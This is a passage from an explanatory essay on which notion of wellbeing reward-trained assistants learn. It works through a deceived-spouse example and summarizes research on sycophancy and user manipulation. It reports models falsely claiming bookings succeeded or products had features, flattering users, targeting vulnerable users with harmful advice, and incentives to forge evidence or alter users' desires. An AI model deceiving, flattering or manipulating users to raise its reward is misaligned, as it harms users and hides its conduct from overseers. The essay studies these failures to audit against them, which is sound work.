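But the system still acts on the score. If a forged letter and a genuine one are equally well written and get equal scores, training doesn't teach the assistant to prefer the genuine one. The result affects the wife whatever question the contractor was answering. For this pair of letters, the score ranks the two outcomes equally, as hedonism does, even if someone built it only to measure prose style.

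For general-purpose assistants, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends a different target, the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows a person's values with certainty. It helps her make an informed choice without manipulating her or trying to optimize her life. Some of its answers would then not depend on any theory of wellbeing. For example, if it refuses to forge letters because good assistants don't forge letters, it doesn't need to work out whether a particular letter would have harmed her. But a good assistant also respects what she values, so it still needs to know whether she values her husband's fidelity or only her confidence in it.

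An auditor should therefore check conduct and outcomes separately. Suppose the wife asks where her husband is, and the assistant truthfully answers that it doesn't know. The auditor can have the reward model score this exchange with a faithful husband, with an unfaithful one, and in a third version where the assistant falsely says he is in a meeting. If the score falls only in the third version, the system has learned a rule against lying. It may never forge a letter, but its score doesn't depend on whether the husband is faithful.

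## Working out what the learner does when engineered experience is on offer

An auditor who knows roughly which score a system has learned can predict what it will do by listing its options, estimating how likely each is to work, and calculating the expected score of each. The family assistant can illustrate this, with an invented situation and numbers.

### Five ways to help the same wife

Suppose the deceived spouse has found the hotel receipt. Her husband denies everything, but she now believes, correctly, that he is having an affair, and she asks the assistant for help. As before, $s$ is 1 if he is faithful and $b$ is 1 if she believes he is. Let $h$ be her pleasure, with negative numbers for unhappiness. The assistant has five options:

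- Open repair: it tells her what it knows and helps the couple work on the marriage. There is a 60% chance that he ends the affair and she can see that he has ($s = 1$, $b = 1$, $h = 6$). Otherwise the affair goes on and she knows it ($s = 0$, $b = 0$, $h = -4$).
- Staged evidence: it forges an innocent explanation for the receipt, and the affair goes on ($s = 0$). There is a 95% chance that she believes the forgery ($b = 1$, $h = 6$). Otherwise she sees through it ($b = 0$, $h = -4$).
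- Experience machine: it connects her to a machine in which she seems to have a faithful husband ($s = 0$, $b = 1$, $h = 10$).
- Secret repair: it works on the husband without telling her. There is an 80% chance that he ends the affair, but she goes on believing in it either way ($b = 0$, $h = -1$).
- Changing her: over months of conversation, it brings her to want him to have other lovers, as he already does ($h = 5$). By her old desire, $s$ and $b$ are both 0. By her new one she has what she wants and knows it, so both are 1.

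In the last option, the assistant has to give her a new desire that the facts already satisfy. Removing her wish for fidelity would not be enough, because if she had no desire about his conduct, nothing he did could satisfy her.

For the objective list, take the score

$$4s + 3K + 0.3h$$

where $K$ is 1 when $s = b$ and 0 otherwise. Here $s$ always means the husband's fidelity, since fidelity is on the list whether or not she wants it. Open repair scores $4 + 3 + 1.8 = 8.8$ if it works and $3 - 1.2 = 1.8$ if it fails, which averages to 6.0. The other expected scores follow in the same way:

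| Option | Hedonism ($h$) | Belief-only ($b$) | Fact-only ($s$) | Awareness ($s\,b$) | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open repair | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| Staged evidence | 5.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Experience machine | 10.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Secret repair | −1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Changing her, by her old desire | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Changing her, by her new desire | 5.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |

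If we go by her old desires, a learner that scores either pleasure or belief chooses the machine. Nobody can build such a machine yet, but without it both learners would choose staged evidence. Better odds of repair would not help much, because even certain repair would give her 6 points of pleasure, while the machine would give her 10.

A learner that scores only the facts chooses secret repair, which leaves the wife unhappy and probably wrong about her husband. The awareness score favours open repair but gives every other option zero. A learner that used it would choose open repair even with a 1% chance of success, and if open repair were impossible, it would rank reforming the husband and putting the wife in a machine equally.

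If we judge the last option by her new desire, the fact-only and awareness learners both switch to changing her, and the belief-only learner is indifferent between changing her and the machine. A belief-only theorist who accepts the account of pleasure in Heathwood's *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* probably has to use the new desire, because on that account the changed wife's 5 points of pleasure must come from some desire she now has.

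### How much pleasure it takes to outweigh the rest

Open repair wins on the objective list, but only at the current level of machine pleasure. The machine earns nothing for fidelity or knowledge, so its score is $0.3h$, and it overtakes open repair when

$$0.3h > 6, \quad \text{that is, when } h > 20$$

Changing her requires only half as much pleasure, because the changed wife is right about her marriage and so keeps the 3 points for knowledge. Her score of $3 + 0.3h$ exceeds 6 once $h$ is above 10. The result also depends on the probability $p$ that repair succeeds. Repair scores $7p + 1.8$, which is below the 4.5 for changing her when $p$ is less than about 39%. An auditor who finds that a system prefers repair should therefore check how strong the alternatives were.

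A designer could cap the amount of pleasure that counts at, say, 6, which is what a repaired marriage would give her. The machine then scores 1.8 however enjoyable it becomes, changing her scores at most 4.8, and open repair still scores 6.0. But the cap also ignores real pleasure above 6, so the assistant would have no reason to help a happy couple become happier. It also doesn't discount engineered pleasure below 6. If repair had no chance of working, telling her the truth would score 1.8, the same as staged evidence, with or without the cap.

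Another possibility is to count pleasure only when its object is real, as veridical hedonists do. Bramble's survey article, also called *The Experience Machine* (2016), describes a milder version, Fred Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism, on which false pleasures still count, but less than true ones. If false pleasures don't count at all, the machine scores zero on the objective list, however large $h$ is.

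But the changed wife's pleasure is in something real, since her husband does have other lovers. Under the objective list theory, changing her can still come to score higher than repair. Under pure hedonism with the same adjustment, it already does, by 5 points to 2. The adjustment blocks false experience but leaves the learner free to alter the person. The designer must also decide whether false pains count. After a successful secret repair, the wife is unhappy about an affair that has ended, and if that pain counts for nothing, the learner has no reason to tell her.

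### When a hedonist would still choose repair

Hedonists can reject the forged receipt on the grounds that deceptions come to light, and that the victim's misery then outweighs her earlier pleasure. In the calculation above, she has only one chance to see through the forgery. Suppose instead that she has a 5% chance of finding out each year, and gets 6 points of pleasure every year until she does and −4 every year afterwards. An attempt at open repair is worth an average of 2 points a year. Staging then has the higher expected total if the marriage has up to twenty years left, and repair does if it has longer.

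Discovering the forgery would probably also hurt the wife more than discovering the affair, since she would learn that her assistant had helped to deceive her. And if people learned that assistants forge evidence, honest husbands would find it harder to reassure their wives. A hedonist who cares about everyone's pleasure has to count all of these effects.

This reply gets weaker as the technology improves. If the yearly risk of discovery falls from 5% to 1%, staging scores higher even over sixty years. The reply also depends on the learner counting later harm. If the assistant's reward covers a single conversation, the wife's discovery ten years later has no effect on training, however bad it is for her.

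In the machine, the reply almost entirely fails because she cannot find out. A hedonist can still worry that the machine will go wrong. Bramble answers that we can stipulate that it won't and ask whether the machine is best for her, and most people still say no. A hedonist could also argue that simulated people would never be subtle enough to give her the pleasures of love. Bramble thinks these missing pleasures would have to be worth an enormous amount to outweigh everything else the machine supplies. In the example, a hedonist would prefer open repair only if those pleasures were worth more than 8 points.

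### A wife who asks for the machine

So far the wife has wanted a faithful husband. Suppose instead that she understands what the machine does and asks for it. She would rather have the experience of a faithful marriage than the marriage she has, and she doesn't mind that the experience would be false. The machine now satisfies her desire, so a fact-only learner scores this option 1 instead of 0. Counting only informed desires doesn't change the score, because she knows all the relevant facts.

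Most people who asked for the machine would probably still want the real thing. Let $w$ be the strength of her desire for fidelity and $v$ the strength of her desire for the experience. Secret repair is worth $0.8w$ to her and the machine is worth $v$, so the fact-only learner chooses the machine when $v > 0.8w$.

Cases of this kind cast doubt on the usual view that the experience machine refutes hedonism but not desire theories. In *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, Lowe and Stenberg (2017) argue that if the machine is a serious problem for one theory, it is for the other too. One of their two objections to desire theories closely resembles the familiar objection to hedonism.

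Bramble presents a similar challenge. A desire theorist says the machine is bad for people because they want contact with reality. But some people have no such desire, and they still seem to miss out on something if they plug in. Bramble reports that when someone says she would welcome the machine, we tend to think she is mistaken, and not just about what she wants. He notes that Nozick agreed, holding that people want a connection to reality because it matters, and that it would matter even for someone who didn't want it.

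A desire theorist can reply that the volunteer is not making a mistake. Bramble calls people like her rare, but they were not so rare among Weijers's students, and fewer people may share Bramble's reaction than he supposes. Lowe and Stenberg's claim is also conditional. If someone thinks the machine would be good for people who want it, the claim gives them no reason to reject desire theories.

The theories also differ over whether the volunteer's consent contributes to her wellbeing. For a hedonist, consent does not in itself make her better off. If the machine gives her more pleasure than any alternative, it is best for her even if the assistant connects her to it in her sleep. A hedonist can still object that this would wrong her, but a learner rewarded only for her pleasure cannot take that objection into account. Neither can a learner that scores only her beliefs, since the machine can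 make her believe that she never left home.

On the fact-only view, consent is imperfect evidence of desire. The wife might ask for the machine because she is exhausted, or because the assistant has told her that repair is hopeless. Her desires may also change once she is inside. Since she would forget choosing the machine, she would believe her marriage was ordinary, and she might again want her husband to be faithful in fact. If the learner counts her desires at each moment, this new desire would be frustrated despite her earlier request.

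Forgetting also matters on the awareness view. If she wanted to be in the machine, then once inside she forgets she is there, so she isn't aware that she has what she wanted and gets no benefit. If she wanted only to have certain experiences, she is aware of having them and may benefit. A learner would have to know which of these she wanted, and it can't tell from "yes, connect me".

On the objective list, the machine scores 3.0 whether or not she agrees to it. If the designer adds a good worth $a$ points for living by one's own choices, a machine she requests scores $3 + a$. Open repair would go against her wishes and earn none of these points, so the requested machine scores higher when $a$ is greater than 3.

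Baber argues in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed* (2008) that Nozick's question presupposes a desire theory, so people's answers to it cannot support any theory of wellbeing. A developer who uses consent to decide whether engineered experience is good for someone makes a similar assumption. There are other reasons to require consent, such as respect for a person's control over her own life. But if consent raises the learner's score, the learner can raise its score by getting the wife to ask for the machine, and the easiest way to do that may be to change what she wants.

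### Changing the wife instead of the marriage

Forrester (2024), in *The desire machine*, describes an extreme case in which neurosurgeons alter a person's brain so that she wants everything that actually happens. She returns to the real world, where nothing frustrates her any more, and sinks into lethargy because she never wants anything to be different. Unlike someone in the experience machine, she really has what she wants. Hedonism and desire-satisfaction theory both imply that the operation was good for her, and Forrester thinks this is clearly wrong.

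The awareness requirement, which Forrester defends, does not help here, because the patient's desires are actually satisfied and she knows it. In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, he also argues that the size of a benefit at any time should match the strength of the person's desire at that time. By this measure, the husband's affair stops making his wife worse off once she stops minding it.

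If the desire theorist judges a change of desire by the desires the person had before it, almost every such change is a mistake, because people's desires are nearly always less likely to be satisfied once they stop pursuing them. The wife's old desires would count against changing her, but Forrester points out that, by the same rule, we should never have given up what we wanted as children.

Judging by the later desires leads to the opposite problem. If someone could come to want either a trip to Mars or a woodworking hobby, it seems sensible to prefer that she want the hobby, because she is far more likely to get it. But if desires are better the easier they are to satisfy, the best ones are those the world already satisfies, and the desire machine gives people only desires of that kind.

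One compromise would allow only changes that make a person's desires fit together better. The desire machine replaces her desires all at once, so it would fail this test. Forrester objects that ordinary growing up fails it too, since an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of a five-year-old's, and that a person with no desires at all passes easily. He adds that the test could at most show that she ought not to enter the machine, not that she is worse off inside it.

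A patient assistant poses a further difficulty, because it could move the wife towards wanting an open marriage over a hundred conversations, each making only a small change that fitted what she wanted the day before.

Forrester's own solution is that desires can fit their objects better or worse, as fear fits danger. On this view, a satisfied desire benefits a person more when its object is more desirable for her. Let $\phi$ be the fit of the wife's new desire, between 0 and 1, and suppose that her wish for fidelity fits perfectly. Changing her then scores $\phi$. The fact-only learner prefers secret repair if $\phi$ is below 0.8, and the awareness learner prefers open repair if $\phi$ is below 0.6.

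Forrester's solution handles the case of someone who has come to want every injustice in the world. It helps less with the wife, because wanting an open marriage is not obviously unfitting. Plenty of people want one, and it suits some of them. The problem seems to be that the assistant talked her into it to raise its own score, but fit depends on what she wants, not on how she came to want it. Forrester accepts that his solution gives up pure subjectivism. A developer who used it would have to specify which desires are worth having and for whom, which would mean writing most of an objective list.

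Heathwood defends the unmodified theory in *The Problem of Defective Desires*. He considers several kinds of desire that seem bad to satisfy, including artificially aroused ones, and argues that each is either not defective or defective in a way the theory allows. For example, satisfying a desire can be bad for someone overall if it frustrates stronger desires. That may explain what is wrong with an advertisement that makes people want cigarettes, but not what is wrong with an assistant that creates a desire and also removes every desire that would conflict with it.

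Some induced changes in desire are clearly welcome. Suppose a woman longs for the approval of a husband who despises her, and a counsellor helps her to stop wanting it and to want a life of her own, which she has already begun. The values of $s$ and $b$ under her old and new desires could be the same as those for the wife whom the assistant changed. A rule based only on those values could not allow one change and forbid the other.

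### Rewards that the learner can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build a formal model of this problem. Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. With $x$ for the state of the world and $a$ for the action, the rule for what happens next is

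$$\mathcal{T}(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid x_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

so an action can change the world, the person or both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta(x_t, a_t, x_{t+1})$, and two of them can evaluate the same event differently. If no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. The developer must then choose whose evaluations count.

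In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he rates this at −100. Once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates more of the same at +100. If each step counts as he evaluates it at the time, the total is

$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(x_t, a_t, x_{t+1})$$

After three steps of conspiracy theories, the total is $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, which is more than the zero he would have given to being left alone. Over any period longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert him.

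We can do the same calculation for the wife. Suppose the assistant takes one month to change her, during which her old desire is still frustrated, and that secret repair takes effect at once if it works. Over $H$ months, a fact-only learner that judges each month by her desires at the time scores $H - 1$ for changing her and $0.8H$ for secret repair, so changing her scores higher when $H$ is more than 5. If the learner judges the whole period by her final desires, changing her scores higher from the first month. If it uses her initial desires, changing her never scores higher.

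Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two cognitive states, where the person starts in one and cannot return to it after leaving. If her long-run average reward would be higher after the influence than it could be without it, every optimal policy will influence her over a long enough period.

Shorter horizons remove only some of these incentives. A system that looks only one step ahead cannot carry out a campaign that takes months, but it may still serve clickbait, which pleases a user now and reduces her trust later. A longer horizon lets the system account for that loss of trust, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon would likewise lead a hedonist assistant to account for the risk that the wife discovers the forged receipt, and would also increase its incentive to change her.

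### What current methods reward

Carroll and colleagues ask which of a person's evaluations current training methods implicitly use. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually maximize clicks and similar engagement, which reflect what the user wants at the moment of clicking. This objective is therefore closest to the sum in Bob's case, and it creates the same incentive to change people.

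Standard RLHF for language models is closer to using her final evaluation, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. This comparison treats each small piece of text as one step. If a whole reply is one step, the same training optimizes only the next reply, so it cannot reward persuasion that takes months. A third approach is to learn a person's preferences first and then train the system to satisfy them over long simulated conversations. This approach and inverse reinforcement learning come closest to using her initial evaluations.

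These correspondences depend on strong assumptions, for example that the system can tell the person's state from the conversation and that people's evaluations all change in the same way. Without these assumptions, the learned reward mixes many people's evaluations at many times, and Carroll and colleagues see no reason to expect the mixture to be good.

The annotator is also often not the user, and then the direct incentive is to influence the annotator. A contractor who grades transcripts of the wife's conversations won't come to want an open marriage from reading them. The contractor's grades would reward the assistant for changing the wife only if the contractor took the wife's contentment as a sign of success. If the wife gives the feedback herself and training covers months of use, the assistant has a direct incentive to change her.

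### Choosing whose evaluations count

Carroll and colleagues find two faults in using a person's initial evaluations. It can lock the person into their initial state. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he ever recovers. It can also change the person into someone who no longer shares the wishes the system is serving. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. If the system helps him become one, he will hate it and rate every further step at −10, but the system will keep encouraging him because his earlier self wanted it.

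They compare eight objectives in all:

| Objective | Whose evaluations count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | Hers at the end | Rewards any change that she ends up approving |
| Initial | Hers at the start | Can lock her in, or make her miserable later |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them, and can still reward influence |
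| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Hers now, one step ahead | Limits what the system can do, and can still reward influence |
| Privileged | Those of one state that the developer picks | Someone has to pick it, and the policy can still drive her away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could reach | Often permits only inaction |

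Each of them fails in at least one of the examples. The examples are tiny, so they show that failure is possible but not how common it is.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which permits a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every cognitive state they could reach. The system need not decide which influence is legitimate, because no version of the person would prefer that it did nothing. The researchers think ParetoUD's main weakness is that it is too cautious.

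ParetoUD can do worse in the wife's case, because it can rule out open repair. Suppose each of her possible selves uses the fact-only score. The self who wants fidelity gives 0 to doing nothing and 0.6 to open repair. The self who wants her husband to have other lovers gives 1 to doing nothing, since he already has them, and only 0.4 to open repair. This second self therefore vetoes repair, although she will never exist unless the assistant creates her. Staged evidence, the experience machine and changing the wife all let the affair continue, so both selves rate these options the same as doing nothing, and ParetoUD permits all three.

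The veto would disappear if the developers left out any self that only the assistant could bring about. But that rule would also exclude the later self of the counsellor's client, who no longer wants her husband's approval, if no one but the counsellor could have brought that self about. To keep one of these selves and exclude the other, the developers would have to judge which influence is legitimate, and ParetoUD was meant to make that judgment unnecessary.

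## Testing trained systems for a preference for appearances

An auditor cannot read a formula such as $4s + 3K + 0.3h$ from a trained system, so she can test it with outcomes that look the same to the user but differ in a fact the user cares about. She checks whether the system treats these outcomes differently, then compares the result with what users say once they know the fact.

### Outcomes that look the same

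The honest marriage $T$ and the deceived marriage $F$ make a natural pair. The auditor writes one record for each. In both, the wife asks the assistant to plan an anniversary dinner, it books a table, and she thanks it. The records match word for word except for one line in a log that she never sees, which places her husband at his office in one record and at his lover's flat in the other. The reward model scores both records, and the difference is the *fact gap*:

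$$D_{\text{fact}} = r(T) - r(F)$$

The test is worth running only if the reward model can read the log. If it can and the gap is still zero, the auditor should make two checks before concluding that only appearances count.

One check is to move the line about the flat into a message that the wife reads, which should lower the score. If it doesn't, the reward model may not pick up the line's meaning, or it may score something unrelated to the wife, such as grammar. The other check is to change details nobody cares about, such as the colour of the tablecloth, and see how much the scores vary. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a fact gap of 0.1 means that $T$ wins only 52.5% of comparisons. If changing the tablecloth shifts the score by as much as the fact gap, the auditor should treat the gap as zero.

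A zero gap isn't a fault if the user, knowing all the facts, says she would have been content with either outcome. Auditors can't stage affairs to test this, but they can use less serious facts, such as whether a charity really planted the tree that someone paid for in her mother's memory. They would ask participants to rate the outcome, tell them the truth, and ask them to rate it again. If the ratings fall when participants learn that there is no tree, but the reward model scores both outcomes the same, the model has missed something its users care about. If the reward model scores the real tree higher and the users don't, the score may reflect something like an objective list, or just the tastes of its evaluators.

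### Equal belief, unequal pleasure

Hedonism and the belief-only view both predict a fact gap of zero. To separate them, the auditor needs a second pair of records, in which the wife has the same true beliefs about what she wants and only her pleasure differs. Suppose she wants to finish the family's tax return tonight and doesn't mind whether the evening is enjoyable. In both records the assistant helps her finish it, and she knows it is done. In one she enjoys the work, and in the other she feels nothing much. The *pleasure gap* is the score of the enjoyable evening minus the score of the dull one. Hedonism implies a positive gap, while the belief-only view implies no gap, since she believes either way that she has what she wanted.

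Most people want to enjoy their evenings. If the wife does, she has a further desire that she believes is satisfied in only one of the records, so the belief-only view also predicts a gap. The records therefore have to make clear that she has no such desire, and the auditor has to check that the reward model takes this into account. Anyone who accepts Heathwood's account of pleasure will deny that such a pair is possible, but on that account the two theories are the same.

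| Fact gap | Pleasure gap | Nearest theory | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Belief-only desire view | The score has nothing to do with the user |
| None | Positive | Hedonism | Evaluators liked cheerful conversations |
| Positive | None | Desire satisfaction | Evaluators disapproved of affairs, whoever they harm |
| Positive | Positive | An objective list that includes pleasure | A desire theory, if the reward model assumes that everyone wants to enjoy herself |

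### Letting the system choose

Some systems have no separate reward model to test, and training doesn't always produce a policy that maximizes the reward. The auditor should therefore also observe what the system does when it can give a person either what they want or only the appearance of it.

Let $v_b$ be the value that the system's choices place on the user's belief, and $v_s$ the value they place on the fact. Faking always works in this test. An honest attempt works with probability $q$, and if it fails, the user knows that it has failed. Faking is then worth $v_b$ and an honest attempt is worth $q(v_b + v_s)$, so the system should switch to honest attempts once $q$ exceeds

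$$q^* = \frac{v_b}{v_b + v_s}$$

The auditor raises $q$ step by step and notes the value at which the system switches from faking to making an honest attempt. If it switches at 80%, the fact is worth a quarter as much to the system as the belief. If it still fakes when an honest attempt would succeed 99% of the time, the fact is worth at most about 1% as much.

A rule against lying would distort this calculation, because a system that never lies would refuse to fake at any $q$, even if it gave the fact no weight. Some of the choices should therefore let the system create the appearance without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives an example. People tried to discover a rule behind sequences of numbers, and an ordinary chatbot tended to offer them examples that fitted their guess. When the guess is narrower than the true rule, such examples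 all fit the true rule too, but they can never show that the guess is wrong. Participants became more confident over three rounds. Of those who instead saw random sequences that fitted the true rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among the chatbot's users.

### Shoppers who learn what they bought

*RLHS* comes close to the paired test with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot can see a table of features for three products, while the customer has to ask about them. The customer needs one particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and in some versions also wants the lowest price. The researchers defined the customer's *true utility* as follows:

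- If the customer buys nothing, it is 0.
- If the product lacks the required feature, it is −1.
- Otherwise it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

For example, if two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860, a customer who buys the dearer one gets 0.77.

In training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who visited two shops and said whose service was better. The researchers trained one set of chatbots on verdicts given straight after the conversation, and another on verdicts given after the customer had learned something about how the purchase turned out. The table shows the results for the smaller of their two chatbots, Llama-2-7B, under two training methods, DPO and PPO. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that, unlike DPO, uses a reward model. Satisfaction scores range from −1 to 1.

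| Method | When the customer judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After learning the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After learning the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The advice in the first row left customers almost as satisfied as they could be, but it was much worse than no advice, since a customer who bought nothing would have scored 0. As training on immediate verdicts continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

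The researchers then recruited 200 people in the United States and assigned half to each kind of chatbot, this time using Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Participants received a product requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

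| Measure | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on later verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' ratings were indistinguishable before users learned the facts, but differed by more than a point afterwards. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating had no significant correlation with true utility. These results are good evidence that people care about something the immediate ratings missed, and the simulations show that training on such ratings can make a chatbot worse at providing it.

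This study isn't quite the paired test, because the two chatbots said different things, so participants compared conduct as well as outcomes. They also shopped for an assigned feature and didn't keep a real television. But the most important difference from the deceived spouse is that every buyer learned the truth within minutes.

*RLHS* reports a failure by a chatbot trained on feedback given after the outcome. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, preferably a cheap one. The chatbot recommended a suitable machine for $950 and never mentioned another with adjustable racks for $770. The customer would learn about the machine they bought, but not about the one they had missed. The failure suggests that the training had taught the chatbot to be careful only about facts the customer would eventually discover.

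### Manipulation aimed at a few users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already received safety training and behaved well at first in most of their settings. After a few rounds of training, it had learned to deceive users or encourage them in harmful behaviour whenever this earned better ratings. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters did the same.

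One setting resembles the pair of anniversary records. A user asks the assistant to book something, and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the tool's output and tends to rate the assistant poorly if it mentions an error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of making it.

In another setting, simulated users discussed their problems with the model as they might with a therapist. Most rewarded it for sensible advice, but a minority rewarded it for encouraging habits that harmed them. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from information about their background. It encouraged their harmful habits and behaved appropriately with almost everyone else.

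An average over all users would hide this. Someone who tests the model on 50 randomly chosen users has about a 36% chance of including none of the vulnerable ones, because $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. She would need 149 users for a 95% chance of including at least one, and even then she might dismiss a single bad conversation as an accident. A better method is to keep the request the same and vary the person who makes it. For the family assistant, an auditor could test the wife's question about the late meetings as asked by a confident woman with many friends, and then by a lonely one who relies on the assistant for company.

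Standard tests did little better than random sampling. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through benchmarks for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Training often hardly changed the scores, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently than before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores without removing much of the harmful behaviour.

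The researchers also used another language model to remove training conversations that it classified as harmful. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage them instead. That behavior would pass a test that checks only for false statements.

When the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by saying that the advice would be good for the user. An auditor who read a system's reasoning to find out its theory of wellbeing could therefore be badly misled. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, and suspect that training taught the model to justify whatever earned high ratings.

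The main limitation is that all the users were simulated. The researchers argue that the results matter as long as a few real users would give feedback like this, which is plausible. But the experiments don't show how strongly real feedback, most of it sensible, would push a large commercial model in the same direction. The conversations were also short. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm, so the prediction that longer horizons reward slower and deeper influence remains untested here.

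### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

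One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

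This kind of trial could not have settled the matter. It compared the two versions by users' ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used the product. If people prefer flattery at the moment they rate it, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on all three. OpenAI had measured how good the outcome looked to users in both training and the trial, but had not asked them again after they knew more, as the paired test requires.

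The episode involved real users and one of the most widely used models in the world, which makes up for some of the weaknesses of the simulations. It is weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The account also comes from OpenAI itself. It supports the view that user ratings contributed to the problem, but not that they would have caused it alone.

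### How people rate assistants that flatter them

If users disliked flattery, training on their ratings would reduce it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether users dislike it in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real past conflict with another person over eight rounds with an assistant that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done.

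People whose assistant took their side rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right than the other group did, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people also rated such replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were more inclined to use the assistant again. They often described the assistant as objective or fair. A husband who discussed his affair with an assistant like this might well become surer that he was right and less ready to apologize, and still rate the assistant highly.

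Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral assistant, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore show that people prefer agreement to disapproval, which is less surprising than a preference for flattery over balanced advice would be. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) does use a neutral assistant for comparison. Cheng and colleagues also did not ask participants to rate the assistant again after learning that outsiders had judged them to be in the wrong, so we don't know how many would have regretted the advice.

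Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, one was given no special instructions, and two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the accurate version, 59.6% for the ordinary one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. In two studies with human participants, 200 people discussed political questions with one of the versions, and 198 used one to improve their emails. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one.

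Each study had only about 50 people per version, so small differences could easily have gone unnoticed. The accurate version was also instructed to point out flaws in people's reasoning, so people may have disliked its manner rather than its accuracy.

A much larger experiment found a limit to how much flattery people want. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 kinds, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one, or decided without chatting.

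The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since it gave 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who used it moved away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and became slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82.3% expected the opposite. Extra sycophancy weakened the chatbot's benefit, and participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable.

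This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who compared approval with disapproval in personal quarrels, where people have more reason to want someone on their side. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, mostly on matters that didn't involve anyone's pride. Together with Naveed and Fain's results, their findings suggest that people like about as much agreement as ordinary models already provide. If so, training on user ratings would stop well short of the most extreme flattery, but would also work against making the assistant much more willing to disagree.

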